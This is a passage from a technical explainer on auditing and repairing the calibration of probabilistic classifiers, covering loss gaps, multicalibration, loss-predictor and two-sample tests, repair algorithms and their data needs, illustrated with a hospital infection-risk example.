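With weights of +1 and −1, as for 0-1 loss, the standard deviation is at most 0.5 if the forecasts are right, so 2,500 cases give a standard error of at most 0.5/√2,500 = 0.01. Halving that takes 10,000 cases. For the hospital's more lopsided losses, a standard error of 0.01 would take about 31,000 patients.

A gap that isn't statistically significant is not necessarily small. With 100 cases and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05, and the hospital would miss a real gap of 0.08 more often than not. A buyer can judge whether the gap is small from the upper end of its confidence interval.

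Spiegelhalter's test, the standardised version for squared loss, has a related weakness. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes experiments that deliberately spoiled a classifier's calibration. Spiegelhalter's test gave weaker evidence of the miscalibration than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts cases into bins by forecast and compares predicted with real counts in each bin. This is plausible because errors in different bins can't cancel in the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Ben, who forecast ten infections among fifty patients and saw none, would fail that test.

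### Many losses at once

A seller with many customers has to check many losses, and the largest of many noisy gap estimates is usually well above zero even when every true gap is zero. The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold for each check so that the chance of any false alarm stays at 5%. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Number of checks | Standard errors needed to flag a gap | Cases needed to flag an estimated gap of 0.02 |
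|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 7,600 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 10,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 18,600 |

The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of checks because the probability of a chance deviation falls quickly with its size. But the seller has to fix the list of checks before looking at the labels. An analyst who looks for suspicious patterns and then tests them on the same patients has in effect run far more checks than they report.

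Auditing infinitely many losses requires a different method, based on the fact that best responses depend on thresholds. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) defines the cutoff calibration error as the largest average error over any interval of forecasts, counting cases outside the interval as zero. It can be estimated by sorting the cases by forecast and keeping a running total of y − p(x). The total over any interval is the difference between two points on this running total, so the worst interval runs between its lowest and highest points. The estimate is the difference between those two points divided by n, the number of cases.

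The gap is then at most twice the cutoff error for every loss with weights between −1 and 1, because a threshold weight of +1 below a cutoff and −1 above it is one interval minus another. Anna's cutoff error is 0.1 and Ben's is 0.2, so this one check flags both forecasters. The cutoff error for the ten alternating forecasts is only 0.01.

Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with 95% probability, the estimate is within about 22/√n of the truth. With 2,500 cases this is 0.45, which is too wide to be useful, but the actual noise is much smaller. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) use the same range in *Measuring multi-calibration*, where they call it the Kuiper metric. They note that for a calibrated predictor its expected value is at most about 1.6 times the standard error of the average error, which is at most 0.016 with 2,500 cases.

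The cutoff error bounds surprise better than it bounds regret. Rossellini and colleagues show that, for treat-or-wait decisions, regret is at most twice the cutoff error when the decision maker is compared only with rules that never switch from treating to waiting as the forecast rises. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that if the comparison includes every function of the forecast, the guarantee can be no better than the order of the error to the power 2/3, however the decision maker responds to the forecast. An error of 0.001 then corresponds to a regret on the order of 0.01.

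In their work on efficient calibration, Gopalan and colleagues can estimate regret only if the alternative rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of forecasts that the rules can sort into "treat" and "wait" in every possible way. The dimension is 1 for rules that treat everyone above a single cut-off, and 10 for rules that treat in up to five separate ranges of forecasts, such as the one used by the doctor who knew the alternating pattern. It is infinite for functions required only to change gradually. The paper's upper bound on the number of cases needed is proportional to this dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

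### Many groups at once

Measuring error by group adds a second problem, because estimates for small groups are noisier. The largest raw error therefore tends to come from a small group by chance. In a group of ten with forecasts near 1/2, the Kuiper metric can average up to about 0.25 even if every forecast equals the true probability.

Guy and colleagues used survey data on 134,094 California households to show how badly this can mislead. They trained a model to predict whether a household had a tablet computer, held out a quarter of the data, and checked up to 1,000 groups with at least ten members each. They then adjusted the forecasts by isotonic regression, which replaces them with the best-fitting values that never decrease as the original forecast increases.

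| Measure of miscalibration | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| All households | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Worst group, no correction for size | 0.407 | 0.535 |
| Worst group, scaled by its standard error | 0.057 | 0.017 |

The uncorrected maximum got worse although the forecasts had improved. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the expected values for the two worst groups would have been about 0.2. The scaled measure multiplies each group's error by the standard error for the whole population and divides it by the group's own standard error, so the error of a group with 1% of the cases is typically multiplied by a tenth. After adjustment, the worst scaled error was still about six standard errors, which suggests that at least one group had a real problem that the whole-population figure of 0.004 did not show.

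Guy and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the scaling, serious errors in small groups hardly affect the measure when the overall forecasts are poor. An error of 0.3 in a group with 1% of patients counts as only 0.03. A hospital responsible for such a group should also report that group's own gap and its standard error.

All of these checks need a list of groups, and an auditor may not know where the errors are.

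### Letting a second model look for the errors

Gollakota and colleagues study auditing by a loss predictor, a second model trained to predict the loss of each forecast. Companies already use such models to send difficult inputs to a stronger system or to choose which cases to label. Each forecast already implies an estimate of its own loss, the self-estimate H(p(x)). If the loss predictor is more accurate than the self-estimate, the forecasts are flawed.

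What the second model can find depends on what it sees:

| The second model sees | It can exploit failures of |
|---|---|
| the forecast | calibration |
| the forecast and the record | multicalibration |
| also a representation of the case | multicalibration for groups defined by that representation |

A representation can be internal, such as the values in a neural network's last hidden layer. These values can in principle be computed from the record, so having them only saves computation. An external representation, such as a doctor's opinion, can contain information that isn't in the record.

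Let g(x) be the second model's prediction of the loss. Its advantage α is the reduction in average squared error compared with the self-estimate:

α = E[(ℓ(y, p(x)) − H(p(x)))²] − E[(ℓ(y, p(x)) − g(x))²].

Gollakota and colleagues prove that, for a proper loss, an advantage of α implies a multicalibration failure of at least α/2.

1. Let δ(x) = g(x) − H(p(x)) be the second model's correction to the self-estimate. Expanding the squares gives α = 2E[δ(x) · (ℓ(y, p(x)) − H(p(x)))] − E[δ(x)²].
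2. The last term can only lower the advantage, so E[δ(x) · (ℓ(y, p(x)) − H(p(x)))] ≥ α/2.
3. The real loss minus the self-estimate is (y − p(x)) · H′(p(x)), as derived earlier. Therefore E[δ(x) · H′(p(x)) · (y − p(x))] ≥ α/2.

The left side of the last line is the average error under the weighting c(x) = δ(x) · H′(p(x)), which uses only the second model's inputs. So the loss predictor's large corrections also show where the forecasts fail.

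The converse holds with a weaker rate. If some δ with values between −1 and 1 gives E[δ(x) · H′(p(x)) · (y − p(x))] ≥ β, then predicting H(p(x)) + β · δ(x), clipped to [0, 1] if the loss lies in that range, has an advantage of at least 2β² − β² = β². A failure of β = 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01.

Under squared loss, the flat forecast of 0.18 has a self-estimate of 0.148 for every patient, and the gap is zero. A second model that sees only the forecast can't improve on this self-estimate, because the forecast is calibrated. One that also sees age from the record can learn that the average loss is 0.224 for patients over seventy and 0.096 for the others. Its advantage, the reduction in squared error relative to the self-estimate, is 0.4 × 0.077² + 0.6 × 0.051² ≈ 0.004. This is small, but the self-estimate's squared error is itself only 0.06, and most of that is unavoidable randomness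 in the labels.

### The loss-prediction experiments

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public data sets, Credit Default, with 13 groups, and Bank Marketing, with 15. The groups were combinations of features such as occupation, education and gender. The base models were naive Bayes, support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression, decision trees and multilayer perceptrons (simple neural networks). They then tested whether loss predictors that used the record and the forecast could estimate squared loss better than the self-estimate. The loss predictors were regression trees, XGBoost (an ensemble of many small trees), support vector regression and a multilayer perceptron.

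They measured each base model's multicalibration error as the largest smoothed calibration error in any of the groups. The loss predictors' advantage rose with this error across base models and kinds of loss predictor. They also measured the advantage within each group, using the perceptron as loss predictor. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes, the advantage was larger in the groups where the base model was worse calibrated. For logistic regression, random forests and multilayer perceptrons, it was negligible in every group. They had expected decision trees to be well calibrated without adjustment, but the trees were among the poorly calibrated models.

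The theorem doesn't guarantee this correlation, since it concerns the weighted errors δ(x) · H′(p(x)), and the experiment measured unweighted calibration errors. Those errors could have been concentrated near p(x) = 1/2, where the weight is close to zero, but in these data they evidently weren't. The test was narrow, with two tabular data sets of about a dozen groups each, and a negligible advantage for four standard learners doesn't rule out a pattern that none of them could learn.

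### Training a classifier to tell real labels from simulated ones

*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* describes a test that, unlike a loss predictor, doesn't need a loss, and that also works for more than two possible labels. The test closely follows the definition of outcome indistinguishability, except that a learning algorithm has to find the distinguisher.

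1. Copy each held-out case and replace its real label with one drawn from the predictor's probabilities. There are now two rows per case, with the same record.
2. On one part of the cases, train a classifier to say which rows are simulated.
3. On the rest, compute how often a simulated row gets a higher score than a real row, over all pairs of one simulated and one real row, breaking ties at random.
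4. Reject the predictor if this fraction exceeds 1/2 + δ by more than chance allows, where δ is the tolerance.

The fraction is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and it is about 1/2 if the classifier can't tell the rows apart. The separation between the real and simulated worlds is the AUC of the best possible classifier minus 1/2. It is at least half, and at most all, of the largest advantage any yes-or-no test could have. For the flat forecast, the largest advantage is 0.096, the best possible AUC is 0.563 and the separation is 0.063.

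When the true separation is below δ, the test rejects with probability at most 5% (or whatever level the auditor sets) in the limit of many cases. A bad classifier can make the test miss problems, but it can't cause extra false alarms, because its true AUC can't exceed the best possible one. If the classifier's estimates of how much likelier each row is in the simulated world are off by r on average, they understate the detectable separation by at most 2r.

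Splitting the cases between training and testing leaves fewer for each. Cross-fitting uses every case for both by scoring each of, say, five parts with a classifier trained on the other four. Cross-fitting requires that changing one case barely changes the classifier.

In simulations with 200 features and between 1,000 and 3,000 cases, the splitting and cross-fitting versions of the test both rejected a correct predictor between 3.6% and 5.4% of the time, against a target of 5%. Cross-fitting rejected a badly wrong predictor more often than splitting did, and both rejected it more often than GRASP, an earlier test. When only five features mattered, the test detected errors more often with a classifier designed to pick out a few relevant features than with ordinary logistic regression or XGBoost.

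The test also distinguished models that could not be told apart by accuracy. The models were trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothes (Fashion MNIST), with 60,000 left for evaluation. The table gives the smallest tolerance at which each model passed the test.

| Model | Digits: accuracy | Digits: tolerance | Clothes: accuracy | Clothes: tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
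| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.070 |
| XGBoost | 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.87 | 0.021 |

The random forest and XGBoost were about equally accurate, but labels drawn from the random forest's probabilities were much easier to tell from real ones. I would not read the XGBoost figures as proof that its probabilities are nearly right, because each tolerance is a lower limit on the separation between real and drawn labels. The distinguisher was also an XGBoost model, so it may well miss the same patterns as the model it audited.

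Letting a classifier search for the error also makes the audit less sensitive. With half of the 1,000 hospital patients reserved for testing, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.017, so even the best possible classifier's AUC would be less than four standard errors above 1/2. An auditor who already suspected age could use all 1,000 patients to compare forecasts with infections among those over seventy, and would find an error of more than six standard errors.

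### What a passed audit shows

When a predictor fails an audit, the evidence is a weighting, a group or a classifier that anyone can check on new patients. A pass is evidence only against the failures the audit could have found. Suppose the best loss predictor in a class has an advantage of at most 0.0004, and the class also contains the corrected self-estimates. Then, by the converse theorem, no weighting that the class can express has a failure larger than 0.02. To use this bound, the auditor must have found the best loss predictor or something close to it, which training doesn't guarantee.

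A loss predictor for squared loss can't detect errors where the predicted probability is 1/2. The classifier test can, because it compares the labels themselves, but it also flags errors that wouldn't change any customer's decision.

Neither method finds errors that depend on something no feasible learner can extract from the record, as when a pseudorandom function decides who survives.

A predictor can also fail the test only because the auditor's second model uses a blood marker that the vendor never had, which isn't evidence that the vendor was careless. To judge the vendor's work, the auditor has to repeat the test with only the columns the vendor had.

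## How is a predictor trained to have small gaps?

A developer can use a loss gap found in an audit to correct the forecasts. The gap is the average of the error y − p(x) times the weight w(x), so a positive gap means the forecasts are, on balance, too low where the weight is high. Raising each forecast in proportion to its weight shrinks the gap. Many training methods repeat this correction with different weightings until no large gap is left.

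### One repair

Let G be the gap for the weighting w, and replace p with p + ηw for some number η. The average squared distance from the true probabilities becomes

E[(p* − p − ηw)²] = E[(p* − p)²] − 2ηG + η² · E[w²].

This is smallest at η = G/E[w²], which reduces the squared distance by G²/E[w²]. A corrected forecast may be below 0 or above 1. Moving it to the nearer of the two brings it closer to p*, which always lies between them.

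The average squared loss on real labels equals the predictor's average squared distance from p* plus E[p*(1 − p*)], which does not depend on the predictor. When training lowers the loss, the distance therefore falls by the same amount, so the developer can measure the fall even though nobody can observe the distance itself.

The purchased predictor gave 0.30 to 200 patients and 0.05 to the other 800, but 15% of those 800 had an infection. Its gap was 0.72. The weights are −1 for the treated patients and 9 for the rest, so E[w²] = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 81 = 65 and η = 0.72/65 ≈ 0.011. The repair changes 0.30 to 0.289 and 0.05 to 0.150. Since 0.150 is above the hospital's cut-off of 0.1, its doctors now treat everyone. The new best responses have a gap of only −0.002, and the real loss falls from 1.22 to 0.82 per patient. The squared loss falls much less, from 0.152 to 0.144, so a developer who tracked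 only the squared loss might have skipped the repair.

One repair was enough because all the error was in one group of patients, who also had by far the largest weight. In general, corrected forecasts lead to different actions with different weights, so the developer has to measure the gaps again.

### Repeating the repair

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used such a loop in 2017 to make a predictor multiaccurate for a whole class C of weightings. Gopalan and colleagues, in their 2023 work on loss minimization, give it in this form:

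1. Compute the residual y − p(x) for each patient.
2. Run a learning algorithm that looks for a weighting c in C whose average product with the residuals is large.
3. If it finds one, replace p with p + σc, move any forecast outside the range back to 0 or 1, and return to step 1.
4. If it finds none, stop.

The learning algorithm is a weak agnostic learner with parameters ρ and σ, where σ is at most ρ. Whenever some weighting in C has an average product of at least ρ with the residuals, the algorithm returns one whose average product with them is at least σ. The tolerance α for the finished predictor must be at least ρ. If σ is small, the algorithm may return a weighting much less useful than the best one.

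The loop must stop because each repair lowers the squared distance from p* by at least σ². By the formula above, with σ in place of η, the squared distance changes by at most −2σ · σ + σ² · E[c²], and E[c²] is at most 1. A predictor that starts at 1/2 for everyone has a squared distance of at most 0.25, so with σ = 0.05 there can be at most 100 repairs. Starting from a better model lowers this limit. The purchased predictor's squared distance is 0.008, so it can go through at most three repairs.

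Step 2 is ordinary supervised learning that predicts the residual. Some learning algorithms accept only the labels +1 and −1. For these, the developer can draw each label at random so that its expected value is the residual. For example, an infected patient with a forecast of 0.3 has a residual of 0.7, so the label is +1 with probability 0.85 and −1 with probability 0.15.

Sometimes a single standard fit is enough. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a logistic regression is multiaccurate for its own features, with tolerance α, if the developer adds a penalty of α times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This holds because the derivative of the average log loss with respect to a feature's coefficient is the average of (p(x) − y) times that feature, and at the best fit the absolute value of this derivative is at most α.

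If C contains the weightings ∂ℓ(c(x)) for the rival rules, the trained predictor has small gaps for all the rivals. Making the gap small for the best response also requires some form of calibration.

### Alternating with recalibration

A developer can recalibrate a predictor by replacing each forecast with the outcome rate among the patients who received that forecast. This lowers the squared distance by the average squared change in the forecasts, which is at least the square of the expected calibration error. But recalibration can break multiaccuracy, and correcting a group's forecasts can break calibration.

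In the table, 30% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones have an infection. The original forecasts are right on average for both age groups, but they are 0.10 for half of the 400 older patients and 0.50 for the other half. Each group repair here shifts a group's forecasts by their whole average error.

| Step | Older, first half | Older, second half | Younger | Multiaccuracy error | Calibration error | Squared distance |
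|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.0160 |
| Recalibrate | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Repair the age groups | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.0023 |
| Recalibrate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared distance falls at every step, so the two kinds of repair can't undo each other forever.

The algorithm that Gopalan and colleagues propose for calibrated multiaccuracy runs the multiaccuracy loop, rounds the forecasts to a grid with spacing α²/16, and estimates the expected calibration error to within α/4. If the estimate is above 3α/4, the algorithm recalibrates and returns to the multiaccuracy loop; otherwise it stops. The true calibration error is therefore at least α/2 whenever the algorithm recalibrates, so recalibrating lowers the squared distance by at least α²/4. Rounding and estimation can undo at most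 α²/8 of this decrease. Starting from a forecast of 1/2 for everyone, the algorithm makes at most 1 + 2/α² passes, or 201 for α = 0.1.

For a rich class C, calls to the learner take most of the computing time. The last column uses σ = 0.05 and α = 0.1 and ignores constant factors.

| Goal | Calls to the learner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | O(1/σ²) | 400 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | O(1/σ²) | 400 |
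| Multicalibration | O(1/(α²σ⁴)) | 16 million |

Adding calibration requires few extra calls to the learner because each round of recalibration adds only one, in which the learner finds nothing more to repair. The figure for multicalibration is an upper bound for the best algorithm that Gopalan and colleagues knew of, so the real difference may be smaller. That algorithm also needs a learner that works on subsets containing a share of patients on the order of α²σ², which is 1 in 40,000 in the example. Gopalan and colleagues estimate that calibrated multiaccuracy could easily need a hundred times less data than multicalibration, and they cite earlier work in which multicalibration was often impractical on medium-sized data sets.

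Gopalan and colleagues show that fitting one logistic regression and recalibrating it once with an increasing function can't always produce a predictor that is both calibrated and right on average for each value of each feature. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features and all four combinations are equally common. The probability of infection is 0 with neither feature, 1 with only the first, 1/2 with only the second, and 0 with both. Only the true probabilities meet both conditions. But the first feature raises the risk when the second is absent and lowers it when the second is present, and a score with fixed coefficients can't do both, even after an increasing recalibration.

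They tested a simple version of their algorithm, written in fewer than 100 lines of Python, on synthetic data. Points with label 0 formed two or four clusters, and points with label 1 formed the same clusters shifted slightly. The algorithm used linear regression for the group repairs and isotonic regression for the recalibration. The table compares this single predictor's average losses with those of linear models fitted separately to each loss.

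| Data | Model | Squared | Absolute | Exponential | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clusters, 2 dimensions | fitted to each loss | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| | calibrated multiaccuracy | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.65 | 0.635 |
| | plain linear regression | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 1.22 |
| 4 clusters, 4 dimensions | fitted to each loss | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| | calibrated multiaccuracy | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.53 | 0.58 |
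| 4 clusters, 10 dimensions | fitted to each loss | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| | calibrated multiaccuracy | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.22 |

After three to five rounds, the single predictor mostly did about as well as the specialised models, while plain linear regression did badly on the absolute and log losses. The single predictor's large lead in the last row is doubtful because the linear model for the log loss was probably poorly fitted. That model scored 0.57, not far below the 0.69 of a constant forecast of 1/2, although a linear model reached a squared loss of only 0.08. The experiments compared losses but did not measure loss gaps.

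### Repairing decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues propose an algorithm that a seller can use to repair the forecasts for all its customers when each chooses among K actions. Each forecast is now a list of probabilities, one for each condition.

1. Search all divisions of the possible forecasts into K regions with flat boundaries, and find the one in which the average errors, weighted by the regions' shares of cases, add up to the largest total.
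2. Add to each forecast the average error of its region.
3. Move the result back to a valid list of probabilities if necessary.
4. Repeat until the largest total is at most ε.

For the purchased infection forecasts and K = 2, one such division separates the patients with a forecast of 0.05 from those with 0.30. The average errors in the two groups are 0.10 and 0, so the forecasts become 0.15 and 0.30, which are exactly right.

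Zhao and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after O(K/ε²) rounds without making the squared error noticeably worse. If the regions have sharp boundaries, a direct count removes the factor K. If region a contains a fraction P(a) of the cases and has an average error of length d(a), step 2 lowers the squared error by the sum of P(a) · d(a)² over the regions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least the square of the total in step 1, so it is more than ε². The squared error of a list of probabilities is at most 2, so there are at most 2/ε² rounds, or 200 for ε = 0.1. In Zhao and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, about five rounds were enough.

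The search in step 1 is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues make it suitable for gradient descent by letting each forecast belong partly to every region, with shares that change smoothly. Sharp regions are limits of these soft ones, so a predictor that is accurate for every soft division is also accurate for every sharp one. Gradient descent may still miss the worst division, and the algorithm then stops too early.

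### How much data the repairs need

All these loops measure errors on a sample. With 1,000 patients, the multiaccuracy error for those over seventy has a standard error of about 0.009, so repairing smaller errors would mostly fit noise and could move forecasts away from p*. Reusing the same patients for every repair makes this worse, because later repairs adapt to the peculiarities of that sample.

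To avoid this, the proof for calibrated multiaccuracy uses fresh patients in every round, which makes its bound on the number of patients needed very large. A single recalibration needs on the order of 1/α⁸ patients, and there can be on the order of 1/α² rounds, which gives the 1/α¹⁰ that Okoroafor and colleagues quote for the whole procedure. For α = 0.1, that is about ten billion patients, compared with about a hundred to minimise a single loss.

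For a finite class of tests that don't use the forecast, Dwork and colleagues' original bound on the number of samples needed grew like 1/ε⁴ times the logarithm of the number of tests. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, replaced that logarithm with the fat-shattering dimension of the class, and proved that every method needs a number of samples that depends on it. This dimension is the largest number of cases on which the tests can produce every pattern of high and low values, with a fixed margin between high and low. It is 1 for tests of the form "older than t, and infected", although there are infinitely many such tests.

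Hu and colleagues also consider a developer who already knows something about the truth. Suppose the developer knows that nobody on one ward has an infection and knows nothing about another ward. If the tests cover only the first ward, the developer needs no data. If they cover only the second, the developer may have to learn every patient's probability there. How much data the developer needs therefore depends on the tests and the prior knowledge together, and can't be determined by measuring the complexity of each separately.

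Outcome indistinguishability may be useful when data are too scarce for accurate forecasts everywhere. A detector of obstacles on the road might have an average error of 0.2, while tests that look for large obstacles have an advantage of only 0.01 against it. It could be safer than a detector for which both numbers are 0.1.

Gibbs and Tibshirani trace their n^(−2/5) limit for calibrated multiaccuracy to a conflict between its two conditions. To check calibration at a forecast value, we need many patients with that value, so the forecasts can take only a few values. To be right on average when weighted by a continuous feature, the forecasts have to follow that feature closely, which requires many values. Their method for meeting both conditions has an error that shrinks like n^(−1/3), but it has to go through every function in the class.

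Proper calibration avoids this conflict because it averages errors over all patients below a threshold, so it doesn't need many patients with the same forecast. Okoroafor and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves both proper calibration and multiaccuracy, using about as much data as a developer needs to minimise a single loss.

### Skipping calibration

Gibbs and Tibshirani also built an omnipredictor for proper losses without aiming for calibration. Any proper loss is a mixture of the losses from treatment decisions with different cut-offs, so they find the best rule in the class for each of about √n cut-offs and merge the rules into one forecast.

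The rules for different cut-offs can contradict each other. In their simulated example, a feature has a low, middle or high value for 10%, 60% and 30% of cases, with outcome rates of 30%, 90% and 40%. In the hospital example, each rule can treat only the patients above some value of the feature, or only those below it. At a cut-off of 0.75, only patients with the middle value should get treatment, but the best available rule also treats those with the low value, because there are few of them. At a cut-off of 0.35, the best rule leaves the low-value patients untreated. To match both rules, their forecast would have to be above 0.75 and at most 0.35. The merging procedure resolves this by using the outcome rate among the disputed cases, here 30%, and gives them a forecast of at most 0.35. It merges neighbouring rules in pairs, then merges the results, until a single predictor remains.

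Gibbs and Tibshirani compared this method with calibrated multiaccuracy on simulated data and on sales forecasts that 43 entrants submitted to a competition. The task was to predict whether a Walmart store would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day. Calibrated multiaccuracy did worst in both tests, and on the sales data it did worse than the best single entrant. The theoretical settings for calibrated multiaccuracy would have left only a handful of cases for each round, so they reused all the data in every round and chose the tolerance that worked best.

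These tests measured how much better the best rule for each cut-off would have done, so they are evidence about decisions, not loss gaps. The merging method does not guarantee a small gap, so a hospital that budgets from its forecasts would still need some form of calibration.

### Randomised and deterministic predictors

Several data-efficient algorithms, including the one by Okoroafor and colleagues, produce randomised predictors, which draw each forecast at random from a distribution that depends on the record. Two patients with identical records can then get different forecasts, and an auditor who repeats a query can get a different answer.

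*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* gives a small example where fixing the draws in advance doesn't work. Half the patients have record A and never have an infection, and half have record B and always do. For record A, the predictor forecasts 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 with probability 1/3. For record B, these probabilities are reversed. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the patients with a forecast of 1/3 have an infection, as do two-thirds of those with a forecast of 2/3. But if each record's forecast is fixed at either 1/3 or 2/3, the expected calibration error is at least 1/6.

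If every record were rare, fixed draws would do little harm, because their effects would average out. If a record is very common, the developer can estimate its outcome rate directly. The difficulty comes from records in between, which for a tolerance of 0.1 are roughly those each shared by 0.1% to 10% of patients.

The solution is to allow less randomness for more common records. The algorithm uses part of the data to compute a confidence interval for each record's outcome rate, which is narrow for common records and spans 0 to 1 for rare ones. It then trains a randomised predictor whose forecasts must stay in or near these intervals, and fixes the random draws only at the end. Records that didn't occur in the data are grouped into small cells, and records in the same cell share a draw. The resulting deterministic predictors need no more data than randomised ones, up to logarithmic factors.

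| Goal | Cases needed, earlier deterministic methods | Cases needed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε³ |
| Omniprediction | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1/ε² |
| Panprediction | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |

The table ignores logarithmic factors and the complexity of the classes. Its last row answers the question that Balakrishnan and colleagues left open about predictors that must serve many losses and many groups. For a finite class of tests that may use the forecast, the number of cases needed is the logarithm of the number of tests, divided by ε². With a million tests and ε = 0.05, that is about 5,500 cases. The original bound of Dwork and colleagues gives about three million for a 5% chance of failure. Both figures ignore constants.

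The multicalibration algorithm keeps a separate weight for every group, so its computing time grows with the number of groups, making it impractical for a large class such as all small decision trees. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) studies methods that access the class only through a standard learning algorithm. It shows that estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a new predictor that is multicalibrated.

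### When repair helps beyond ordinary training

If the average product of the errors and some weighting with values between −1 and 1 is β, then adding β times that weighting to the forecasts lowers the squared loss by at least β². So if a developer trains a model until no weighting in the class can lower the squared loss by more than 0.0001 in this way, none has an average product with the errors above 0.01. However, large weights can still produce large gaps. In the infection example, where E[w²] is 65, the gap can be 0.08 per patient even when the squared loss can be lowered by only 0.0001.

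Experiments with real models are consistent with this. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), a comparison of repair methods, found that uncorrected models sometimes already had low multicalibration error, which left little to improve, but that repair generally lowered the error further. It also cites a 2024 study in which ordinary training over certain classes of models was enough to achieve low multicalibration error on tabular data. In the loss-prediction experiments of Gollakota and colleagues, the second model likewise gained almost no advantage on half of the base models.

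Repair is most likely to help when the original model was too simple to represent the groups that matter, or when some errors are much worse for the buyer than others and the seller never considered this. The gains in accuracy are usually small. On the skin-lesion images, decision calibration lowered the squared error by only 0.010, but it almost closed the loss gap in the hospital example.

Repairs also complicate the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) argues that multicalibration is hard to make useful in practice partly because the algorithms round forecasts at every step, which they need to do because the condition refers to the forecast's own value. The 2025 comparison avoids rounding during training by fitting an ensemble of decision trees to an ordinary loss, and this matched and often beat the older methods. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024)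 points out that published pseudocode leaves out a step any hospital would need, in which the developer saves every correction in order and the software applies the whole list to each new patient.

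## Does the comparison work beyond yes-or-no outcomes?

Most of the formulas so far assume that a label is 0 or 1, but the comparison of real and simulated labels also works for other outcomes, such as which bacteria a blood culture shows or how many days a patient will stay in hospital. For these outcomes, the forecast has to contain more numbers, and checking them can take far more data.

### Three possible results

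Suppose the culture can show no infection, an infection that the standard antibiotic cures, or a resistant infection that only a reserve drug cures. The forecast p(x) is now a list of three probabilities, and we draw the simulated label from that list. For a fixed action a, the loss can take three values, and one line covers them all:

ℓ(y, a) = Σⱼ 1{y = j} · ℓ(j, a),

where 1{y = j} is 1 if the label is j and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the same line for the simulated label and averaging gives

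loss gap = E[Σⱼ (1{y = j} − pⱼ(x)) · ℓ(j, a(x))].

With more than two classes, we compute each patient's loss gap by multiplying the error for each class by the loss of the chosen action in that class, then adding up the products. In *Defensive Generation*, Farina and Perdomo expand every test of a multi-class label in this way, so a loss gap is still the signed advantage of a test.

If a group of patients has the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) but the real rates are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the errors are 0, −0.1 and 0.1.

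| Action | Loss: no infection | Loss: ordinary | Loss: resistant | Expected loss | Real loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Standard antibiotic | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Reserve drug | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | −0.3 |

The best response is the standard antibiotic, with a gap of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Waiting has no gap, because an untreated infection of either kind has a loss of 9. An auditor who checked only whether patients were infected would find the 30% forecast exactly right and miss that the reserve drug is now the better choice.

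The errors sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three losses of an action leaves its gap unchanged. With two classes, the errors are equal and opposite, and the formula reduces to the error times the discrete derivative.

Best responses are still optimal on simulated labels when there are more than two outcomes, because that argument applies to one patient at a time and doesn't depend on the number of possible labels. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* proves that the route to omniprediction also works for any finite set of outcomes, by comparing whole distributions. Calibration with tolerance ε₁ means that the probability of any event defined by the forecast and the label differs by at most ε₁ between real and simulated labels. Multiaccuracy with tolerance ε₂ means the same for events defined by the rival's action and the label, with ε₂ as the limit. For losses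 between 0 and 1, the predictor is then an omnipredictor with tolerance ε₁ + ε₂, regardless of the number of classes. But multiaccuracy is practical only for rivals with a limited set of actions. If a rival's action is a number with many decimals, it may identify the patient, and multiaccuracy would then force the forecasts to nearly equal the true probabilities.

### Why full calibration becomes expensive

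To check full calibration, we need enough patients for each list of probabilities that the predictor uses. We can round the lists to a grid, but rounding errors add up across classes, so the grid has to become finer as classes are added. The grid in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* guarantees that rounding changes the probability of any event by at most 0.1. It has 11 points for two classes, 231 for three, about 91 million for seven and 1.7 trillion for ten. (The earlier figure of 8,008 lists for seven conditions allowed larger rounding errors.)

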